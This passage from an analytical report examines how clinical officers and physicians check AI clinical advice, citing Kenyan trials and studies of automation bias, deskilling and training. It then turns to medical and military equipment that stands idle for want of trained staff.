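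That last figure depends heavily on how the panel treated partial compliance, so it may make the officers look worse than they were. Of the 716 responses the panel called unjustified, 487 came from officers who had followed the advice in part, 214 from officers who had not followed it, and only 15 from officers who had followed it fully. The panel seems to have regarded almost anything short of full compliance with sound advice as a mistake. Sometimes it was probably right. But an officer who accepts a recommended drug and leaves out a test the patient cannot afford has also complied only in part, and many clinicians would defend her.

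The flow chart that Agweyu and colleagues published with the trial shows what happened to advice of each quality.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| To some degree unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright and 22% of the safe advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. That ability was limited, since they fully followed unsafe advice about as often as safe advice (21% and 20%). There were only 42 unsafe cases, so these estimates are rough, and the true rate at which officers reject unsafe advice could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 55%.

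If outright rejection counts as an override, these officers fall far short of the break-even condition, which requires f ÷ h to be below 0.046. Leaving out the neutral cases, their ratio is about 0.55. They rejected 17 pieces of unsafe advice and 206 pieces of safe advice. Even if all 17 rejections of unsafe advice spared the patient an error, the officers' rejections would have reduced errors overall only if fewer than one in twelve of the 206 left an error in place. The panel's verdicts make that hard to believe. However, an unjustified decision does not necessarily injure anyone, and most patients in both groups recovered.

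On these counts, officers would have made fewer mistakes if they had accepted every red alert. That conclusion holds only while the advice stays this good, and staff who accept everything would not notice if it got worse. The counts also cover only red alerts in cases where the officer had already committed to a plan. She may have rejected some sound advice because she had already told the patient something else. If the AI had acted first, she would have had no plan to defend, but also none to compare with the output.

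### The earlier safety study

Officers using an earlier version of the software rejected potentially harmful advice at a similar rate. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when officers still had to press a button to get advice. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%). The officer appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. This 42% rejection rate is very close to the 40% in the trial, even though a different panel did the rating. The reviewers' follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

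The paper also reports that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This looks worrying, but it may be weaker evidence about the officers' judgement than it appears. Officers still acted on good advice in more cases than harmful advice (118 against 67), and following good advice usually meant changing what they had written, while following harmful advice often did not. When Agweyu and colleagues looked again at the 37 cases that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's notes. An officer who never read the software's advice could therefore produce much the same pattern, because leaving her plan unchanged would count as following harmful advice of this kind and as ignoring good advice that called for a change.

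The ratings are open to dispute because one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and many of the 37 were matters of judgement. Officers also chose when to use this version, which they did in 47% of consultations, so these may have been the harder cases. The detection rate of about 40% is still useful, but it is a rough estimate from one company's staff.

### How far the Penda results carry

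Penda's clinics are private and urban, with laboratories, reliable supplies and regular training. The company audits its clinicians' work, and reminders built into its records had helped raise compliance with guidelines from 40% to more than 90% before it introduced a language model. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the software might do more good in places with lower standards of care, where there would be more errors to prevent. That is possible, but clinics with fewer tests and drugs would be less able to act on good advice. Their staff would probably also have less help recognising bad advice, because nobody would review the alerts with them afterwards. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early evaluation of software for newborn care at two public facilities in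 Kenya.

### Specialists and less trained checkers

A specialist would probably catch more errors than a clinical officer, but under the formula could still be the less useful checker, because a specialist may also be readier to overrule the software. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a specialist catches 90% of its errors but wrongly rejects 5% of its right outputs. The residual error is 5.3%, slightly above the 5% with no check. An officer who catches only 40% of the errors but wrongly rejects just 1% of the right outputs reduces it to 4.0%. These numbers are invented, but they show that expertise does not guarantee a useful check if a checker's confidence grows faster than their accuracy.

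In their safety study, Agweyu and colleagues describe Google's test of G-AMIE, an AI system that interviewed actors playing patients and drafted diagnoses and treatment plans. By their account, nurse practitioners and physician associates working with the system appeared to do better than primary care physicians, who have more training. The physicians were more confident in their diagnoses and plans but no more accurate, and sometimes less so. This is only indirect evidence of how well each group can check the AI's outputs, because the test measured overall performance with simulated patients, not how many of the AI's errors each group caught.

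The physicians who rated Penda's records for Korom and colleagues often disagreed about what was an error, despite their training, so their judgments are an imperfect standard too. If one of them checked the AI's outputs and another marked her work, the marker would count many of her overrides as errors, and in some of those cases the marker would be wrong. Any estimate of a checker's detection rate therefore depends partly on who decides what counts as a wrong output.

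Specialists and officers probably also catch different mistakes. In one case from the safety study, the software read "FGC" in an officer's notes as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Any clinical officer in the city should spot both mistakes, while a distant specialist might miss the second. Other mistakes take more medical knowledge to catch. For a five-year-old who had been snoring for a month with a runny nose, the software concentrated on sinusitis and did not consider enlarged adenoids. An officer who had not thought of adenoids either would have had little reason to object.

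None of the Penda studies compared how well officers and physicians catch AI errors. Studies that compare people with AI do not answer this question either. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of five language models and Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases, but did not test who could recognise a bad answer. A direct test would give officers and physicians the same AI outputs, with errors planted in a known share of them, and separately record how often each group caught an error and how often it overrode a correct output. The planted errors would need to include those that occur in local clinics, or the test would favour whichever group happened to know more about the errors chosen.

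A less trained checker can do well when the advice points to something she can verify herself. Michigan Public reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Her software showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could judge the advice without a cardiologist's training because she could test it in a minute with her stethoscope. If the software had recommended a particular heart drug, she would have had to trust the recommendation or find somebody to ask.

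## Over-reliance, training and the loss of skill

A checker who knows enough to catch an error may still let it through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. In terms of the break-even condition, it lowers both a checker's detection rate and her false override rate. At the extreme, she accepts everything, and the final decisions are exactly as good as the AI's. Her patients are then no worse off than with an unchecked AI, but her managers are paying for a check they aren't getting and probably think the clinic is safer than it is.

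### How over-reliance arises

One cause is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. But people can be drawn to an AI's answer even after giving their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), the experts first judged correctly whether the share was above or below 25%, then switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake.

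Rare errors also encourage over-reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people wrongly followed automated advice more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is partly reasonable, because someone who has seen the software be right 200 times has good reason to expect it to be right again, and careful checks take effort but almost never find an error. The total harm may also be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations. However, that is a share of all observations, so we can infer little from it about how often they noticed when the AI was wrong.

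Time pressure seems to affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In the tumour-cell experiment, experts gave up correct answers about 7% of the time with or without a time limit, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. The numbers were too small for a proper statistical test. A fourth cause is diffused responsibility, in which each person who shares a decision assumes that somebody else, or the software, has checked it.

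A staff shortage most clearly worsens time pressure. It probably worsens anchoring too, because a doctor in a large hospital can ask a colleague who has not seen the AI's answer, whereas a lone clinical officer cannot. Staffing does not change the AI's error rate, but if nobody follows up the officer's patients, she may work for months without learning that any of the advice was wrong. The shortage could either strengthen or weaken her sense of responsibility. She may be more careful because she has no colleagues to leave the checking to, but she may also come to defer to the software as she would to a senior colleague.

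### Training physicians in Pakistan

The usual remedy for over-reliance is training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps.

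Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with sound recommendations also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so the gap on those three would be about 28 points if the groups did equally well on the rest. The software was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal that summarised the trial.

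The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier Pakistani trial, suggests that the loss of good advice could have a large effect. Among the 58 physicians who completed it, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, almost the same as the 28 estimated above. Physicians who received flawed advice may therefore have done about as badly as they would have with none. This comparison is loose because the two trials enrolled different physicians. But the later trial is better evidence that physicians depend on good advice than that bad advice is worse for them than no advice.

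Neither trial shows how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. In the earlier trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so even trained physicians failed to make full use of good advice. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* compared doctors before and after a course. General practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical test cases afterwards, but by then they had AI to help them, and they were volunteers who had stayed to the end. They also came to rate AI as more accurate, which may have been justified but is not obviously what a course against over-reliance should achieve.

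### Experience

The 2025 trial had only 22 physicians in each group, too few to reliably estimate the effect of experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives clearer evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

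| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but the most experienced readers still erred more than half the time. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital with accurate software could therefore see no difference between its junior and senior readers in everyday work and conclude that either could do the checking.

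A larger study of skin diagnosis had more encouraging results for doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department at Columbia University, reports that nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. With these explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Clinical officers have more practice than most students but less training than physicians, so they would probably fall between the two.

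### Warnings and citations

In a 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried to make physicians more selective. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who judged six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. For each case, this group saw a rating of the recommendation's accuracy and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

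The result is a single score, so it does not show whether the signals made physicians reject more of the correct advice. This matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, while in a clinic most would be right. If the signals did no harm when the advice was correct, an average gain of 7.6 points means a gain of about 15 points when it was wrong. But a gain of 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on correct advice would produce almost the same average. In a clinic where 5% of the advice is wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 0.8 points, and the second would lower it by almost 4. Before buying such a system, a ministry would need to know how the signals affect scores when the advice is correct.

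The traffic light is attractive for understaffed clinics because it gives the checker a second opinion without requiring another person. But it may work less well on real errors than on planted ones. Researchers wrote the errors in the trial, so the three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. In real use, models trained on similar material may all make the same mistake about a local disease. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light only together, so it cannot show which helped.

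Developers often try to make advice easier to check by adding sources or explanations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model's answer differed from theirs and came with a source that seemed to support it, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without such a source. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because the answer had already convinced them. Even so, a citation seems to increase agreement with both good and bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, describes similar findings about explanations, including a study in which explanations made physicians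 agree more with the displayed diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

### From written cases to patients

Written cases differ from practice in ways that could make over-reliance look either worse or better. The Pakistani physicians had no patient to examine or call back, so they lacked some of the evidence that might have contradicted the software. But they had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, all of it for thinking, while the median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes and included talking to the patient. Half of the advice also contained an error, far more than most clinics would see. Some physicians may have become suspicious after the first error, which would be less likely in a clinic where errors were weeks apart.

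There is less evidence from real patients, and it is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary drugs in 10%. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in actual clinics, found no sign that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical model could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This does not show that the physicians would have caught a wrong assessment, because they may have made little use of the chatbot.

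### Knowing about AI

Courses for checkers often teach how AI works. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently in a national-security task. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

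In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, whether it supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, and whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

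People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand a subject. If they are right, a short introductory course could make some checkers more reliant on AI.

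That conclusion needs some caution because Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anybody about AI, so people with different backgrounds may have differed in other ways. The high end of the curve is also uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The rates cover changes after both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance, which is sometimes sensible. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do a task may be wise to take advice on it, but they cannot easily check that advice.

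In 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The cadets knew more about AI and were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. The groups still differed after statistical adjustment for AI knowledge and skill at identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public became much more familiar with AI in that time.

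Deferring less to AI is not always safer. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the air-defence system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Their paper also reports that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates the false override rate. The number of trials matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had no reason to change their answer because it already agreed with the advice.

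### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the first answer acts as an anchor, a checker could protect herself by reaching her own answer before she sees the AI's. The skin-diagnosis study supports this. According to Columbia DBMI, people who saw the AI's suggestion first, including physicians, deferred to it more, especially when it came with an explanation from a language model. The physicians' resistance to bad advice therefore depended partly on having thought about the case themselves.

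The order may matter less for overall accuracy. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources whether it gave its opinion before or after the clinician. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians took about a minute longer per case when the AI gave its opinion second, which would add about half an hour a day for a clinical officer who sees 30 patients.

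Whether judging first is practical for a lone worker depends mostly on what the AI does for her. An officer who examines a patient and writes down a plan has already judged the case, so judging first adds almost no work when software such as Penda's comments on the plan afterwards. If the AI is supposed to save her the work of reaching an answer, judging first means she has to do that work anyway. If she cannot do the task at all, as when software reads X-rays for a nurse who isn't trained to read them, her first judgement would be little more than a guess and would give her no good reason to overrule the AI.

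A checker who judges first can also become anchored on her own mistake, as may have happened to some of the Kenyan officers who rejected safe advice. A reasonable compromise would be for an officer to enter a short provisional diagnosis before the software shows its own, and to wait before telling the patient. That would record her independent opinion, and she would lose little by changing her mind.

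### Losing a skill

A checker who over-relies on AI fails to use knowledge she still has, and in time she may lose it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for polyps that could turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that Polish endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative fall of about a fifth.

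The study was observational, so something other than loss of skill could explain the drop. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Once the clinics had AI, the patients examined without it may also have differed from the rest, for example if doctors used AI in the cases that worried them most. A heavier workload could also have caused the drop, since tired or hurried doctors find fewer polyps. The result is a good reason to look for loss of skill elsewhere but weak evidence that AI caused it.

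A later Norwegian trial tested for this effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The experienced ones had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the inexperienced ones between 100 and 1,000. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

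| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first phase and the last was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval, so the Norwegian doctors probably did not lose as much skill as the Polish figures suggest. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian trial counted a different kind of polyp. It also had no group that worked without AI throughout. Its phases were only months apart, so it does not rule out a loss of skill over ten years of AI use.

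### Never acquiring the skill

Loss of skill is mainly a danger for places that already have specialists. If Ghana's few radiologists became somewhat worse at reading images, most Ghanaians would hardly notice, because no radiologist reads their images now. It would matter far more if the next generation never learned to read images well. A clinical officer who has relied on software for a diagnosis since her first week at work may never learn to make it herself.

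A lack of skill is also harder to detect and repair when the skill never formed than when it was lost. The Polish researchers could see a decline because they had results from before AI was introduced, but no such results exist for a trainee who has always worked with it. A hospital whose specialists are out of practice can switch the software off for a while so that they regain their skill, with help from colleagues who still have it. If a country adopted AI before it had specialists, nobody there could do the work with the software off or judge whether the next version is any good.

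Good results with AI can hide a lack of learning, as happened with the inexperienced endoscopists in Norway. They found polyps in more patients while the AI was on, but after it was removed, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first phase after adjusting for differences between endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Trainees might be expected to improve even without AI over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases. The estimate is imprecise, though, partly because three of the seven endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

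Experiments give some reason to doubt that an officer would still learn from what happens to her patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians an AI that wrongly sorted patients into two groups, even though a treatment worked equally well in both. The physicians could see the outcomes but continued to trust the AI's classification. In a second experiment, the treatment did nothing for either group, and the physicians failed to notice. A lone officer has less to learn from than they did, because many of her patients never come back.

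*Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees' reasoning may weaken if they use language models as "answer engines" rather than to reflect on their own thinking. Much of the support for this warning comes from opinion pieces and surveys, so the effect is plausible but not well established.

### AI as a teacher

People can also learn from the same software, and where there is no specialist they may have no other way to be taught. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result. Red first alerts also fell during Penda's first study. Clinicians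 may have learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them, although the company's changes to its alert thresholds may explain part of the fall.

Trainees probably learn best from software when they have to answer first and then compare their answer with the AI's. Answering first also protects against anchoring, so it may be worth the extra minute even when the AI is right. Practice with the AI switched off has a greater downside, much of which would fall on patients. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than they had before they used it.

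A trainee who reads X-rays can avoid most of that drawback by writing down her own reading before she sees the AI's, since the patient still benefits from both. But when the two disagree, she may not be able to tell which is right. A radiologist who reviewed even a few of the disagreements with her each week could teach her when to doubt the AI, which the software cannot do.

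## Systems that stand unused for want of trained people

The physicians and clinical officers in these studies all had a working system. Many places with few trained staff instead have equipment that nobody can run, or that runs but produces results nobody uses. A ministry deciding how staff should check an AI therefore also needs to know whether they will use it at all.

### From purchase to benefit

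Buying a system does some good only if six things happen. The supplier must deliver it to the right place, and somebody must install it with the power, network or oxygen it needs. The owner must staff it with people who can run it, and they must operate it. Then somebody must understand the output, and somebody must act on it. A checker's work falls within the last two steps.

share of purchases that do some good = delivered × installed × staffed × operated × understood × acted on

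Each share is a fraction of the systems that passed the previous step. If 100 ventilators leave a factory, 90 arrive and hospitals install 72 of those, the installed share is 80%. The product of the shares is therefore exactly the overall share, even if the failures have a common cause.

Moderate losses compound quickly. If each of six steps keeps 90% of the systems that reach it, 53% of purchases do some good. At 80% the figure is 26%, and at 70% it is 12%, although the manager of any single step could truthfully report that most of the systems got through it.

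Under the formula, buying more machines also brings no benefit without technicians to run them. If a district has technicians for ten machines and buys twenty, the staffed share is 50% and only ten machines run, the same number as if it had bought ten. Fixing the worst step helps most, since raising a 50% step to 100% doubles the benefit, while raising a 90% step to 100% adds only 11%.

Equipment can go missing as early as delivery. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the United States spent $200 million sending more than 8,700 ventilators abroad in 2020, and that government auditors found no system for tracking where many of them ended up. Donors are often far from the hospital that has to run the machine, and *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries* reports that they supply as much as 80% of the devices in some poor countries.

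Equipment can also go unused because it has not been installed. Kerala Kaumudi's *Rampaging Pandemic vs Idle Critical Equipment* (2021) quotes an Indian official on the large gap between the number of ventilators his government had delivered and the number hospitals had installed. A lack of trained staff was only one of the causes he listed, along with machines still in warehouses, missing connectors, and hospitals without piped oxygen or suitable wiring.

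### The ScanEagle drones

A drone programme for the Afghan army shows the later losses in unusual detail. *Afghan National Army* (2020), an audit by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), covers the $174 million that the Pentagon spent between 2015 and 2019 on ScanEagle, a small unmanned aircraft that sends live video to the ground. The money bought aircraft, launch sites, spare parts and training from Insitu, a Boeing subsidiary.

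Eighty-seven Afghan soldiers had been certified to operate the system by October 2018. Only 60 of them were doing the job, and the army could not account for the other 27. On an average day, about 17 of the 60 were ill, on leave or absent for unknown reasons. That left 43, or 49% of the certified operators.

Replacing the missing operators would have been slow because training one soldier took almost a year. According to SIGAR, a revised contract provided for no more than 28 students in 50 weeks, so even if every student passed, a full intake would barely have replaced the 27 operators who had gone. The US Naval Air Systems Command, which managed the contracts, disputes the 28-student limit. By March 2019 the United States had spent about $24.4 million on training, or roughly $570,000 for each operator present on an average day. The per-operator figure is crude because some of the money trained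 soldiers who qualified later or not at all.

More training would have solved only part of the problem. The army offered ScanEagle operators no career path, so some soon moved to jobs with better prospects. Senior commanders reassigned others to missions they considered more important. The first students were also poorly chosen, because most lacked the English and computer skills to follow the lessons. The army later required a six-month preliminary course in both.

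The aircraft also flew much less than planned. Insitu reported 12,413 flight hours, 46% of the 27,261 that the Navy had estimated the missions would need. The true number may be higher because the Navy could not produce about 30% of the reports that the contracts required, a gap it blamed partly on a Windows update. If flight hours were missing at the same rate, the crews flew about 17,800 hours, 65% of the estimate. Multiplying the share of hours by the 49% of operators who were present would count the same loss twice, since absent operators are presumably one reason the aircraft flew less.

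Even when the aircraft flew, the army could make only limited use of the video. An American official told SIGAR that crews might be able to launch, fly and recover the aircraft but did not understand how to turn the video into intelligence that could guide operations. Teaching them this had never been a goal of the programme, and officials were reluctant to do it, partly because they feared that some trainee pilots had ties to the Taliban.

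The video was still of some use. US officials credited ScanEagle with helping to find 900 enemy locations in one year, and other advisers worked with Afghan units every day on using such video to call in artillery and aircraft. The army seems to have been able to act on a target it could see on screen, but not to combine the video with other sources for longer-term analysis.

The Pentagon disputed some of the findings. In its 2020 response to the draft audit, the US-led military mission stated that crews at all seven main sites were now flying daily without Insitu staff on site. The contractors had withdrawn because of COVID-19 but still helped by telephone and other applications. With this remote help, Afghan crews had set up three new support sites. In December 2019, the US command had still described every site as heavily reliant on Insitu.

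If the reply is accurate, the staffing problem was less permanent than the 2018 figures suggest, and remote help can replace at least some on-site experts. But SIGAR had received no evidence for a similar claim in January 2020, so some caution is sensible. The reply was also mainly about flying, and daily flights do not show that anyone analysed the video better than before.

The ScanEagle case is evidence about staffing rather than AI, since none of the losses in the audit came from software misinterpreting imagery. An AI that identified vehicles in the video might have helped with the analysis, but the 27 operators would still have been missing.

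### Medical equipment out of service

Hospitals in poor countries have similar trouble with more ordinary machines. In *Effectiveness of medical equipment donations to improve health systems*, Perry and Malkin (2011) found that 38.3% of the 112,040 pieces of medical equipment they examined in developing countries were out of service, with rates in individual countries ranging from under 1% to 47%. The rate in high-income countries is below 1%, according to Imperial College London's *Donated medical equipment inappropriate for developing countries, report shows*.

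The 38.3% figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on hospital inventories. A physician who had worked in West Africa and Nicaragua says in WGBH's *Rage Against the Busted Medical Machines* (2016) that most places where she had worked did not keep their inventories up to date. The error could go in either direction, because an old inventory may include broken machines that the hospital threw out years ago or list a machine as working when it has since failed.

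Newer surveys from Ethiopia found somewhat lower rates. *The availability and functionality of medical equipment* counted 2,259 items at eight specialised hospitals in the Amhara region in June 2023 and found that 25.3% did not work. *Availability and utilization of medical devices in Jimma zone hospitals, Southwest Ethiopia* reports that 34.9% of devices were neither working nor in use. These surveys cover too few hospitals to show that rates have fallen since 2011. The rate in Amhara ranged from 13% at one hospital to 43% at another, which suggests that a hospital's management matters as well as its country's wealth.

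These surveys do not show how many machines stood idle because nobody could operate them. Perry and Malkin name a lack of training as one of three main causes, along with poor infrastructure and poor management of equipment, but "training" could refer to a nurse who cannot use the machine or a technician who cannot repair it. Malkin and Keane (2010), in *Evidence-based approach to the maintenance of laboratory and medical equipment*, pointed out that little data supported even the usual explanations, a lack of spare parts and of highly trained technicians. Counts of broken machines can also miss an operator shortage, because a working ventilator counts as functional even if nobody in the building can use it.

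*Public Health Infrastructure and Management of Health Services* (2024), an audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, separates the causes better. It records why particular machines were idle in public hospitals and clinics in Bihar, one of India's poorest states.

| Equipment in Bihar | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Two X-ray machines at a community health centre, idle for 9 to 18 months | An X-ray technician |
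| Warmers, oxygen concentrators and other equipment for sick newborns at one hospital, idle for more than two years | Staff |
| X-ray, ECG and ultrasound machines at a homeopathic hospital, in store for 8 to 13 years | Technical staff |
| 16 of 89 automated blood cell counters | Mostly reagents, printers or installation |
| 92 of 683 machines at three teaching hospitals | Repairs and maintenance contracts |

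Training would not have brought the blood cell counters into use, nor would a maintenance contract have helped with the two X-ray machines. The state's health department said it had bought the homeopathic hospital's machines to meet the criteria of the Central Homeopathy Council, so they may have served that purpose without anyone switching them on. A rule that requires a human checker could similarly be met without any checking if inspectors look only for a name on a form.

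### Ventilators in Bihar

In spring 2021, during the pandemic, Scroll.in reporters called district hospitals in all 38 of Bihar's districts for the article *In Bihar, district hospitals have ventilators but no staff to operate them*. Of the 33 that confirmed receiving ventilators the year before, 25 had not got them running, largely because they lacked doctors and trained technicians.

The hospital in Gopalganj had three ventilators but no anaesthetist. When a 25-year-old man there needed a ventilator, his family set out with him for Patna, four hours away, without enough oxygen for the journey. He died soon afterwards in a private hospital. Nobody can be sure that a ventilator in Gopalganj would have saved him, but he lost the chance because the hospital had nobody trained to run one.

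Some hospitals lacked the infrastructure to run ventilators as well as the staff. Madhubani's hospital had six ventilators and only one doctor to run them, when its chief surgeon wanted at least three or four doctors. It also had no backup power supply, and some other hospitals lacked oxygen pipes. Hiring was also difficult, since about three-quarters of the state's posts for doctors had been vacant in 2020 and some new recruits refused to go to rural areas.

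The Comptroller and Auditor General of India later found much the same problem in the hospitals it examined. As of March 2022 they had 132 ventilators, of which 71 worked, 4 were broken and 57 stood idle. The auditors blamed the idle machines on a lack of technicians and of working intensive care units. Counting only breakdowns would have put the share of ventilators out of use at 3% instead of 46%.

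The state replied that 44 of the idle ventilators, all at one teaching hospital, were a reserve. If so, only 13 of the 132 ventilators, or about 10%, were idle for other reasons. Keeping a reserve is sensible in a pandemic, but 53 of the 57 idle machines had been unused since February 2021, including during the deadly wave that spring. A reserve is also of little use unless the hospital can call on staff to run it.

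Eight of the other idle ventilators were at the district hospital in Hajipur, where the state had sent them even though the hospital was not using the equipment it already had. An earlier audit, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Audit Report (Performance and Compliance Audit) for the year ended March 2020*, found that the hospital's cardiac care unit, which had a ventilator, a defibrillator and monitors, had been locked since 2014.

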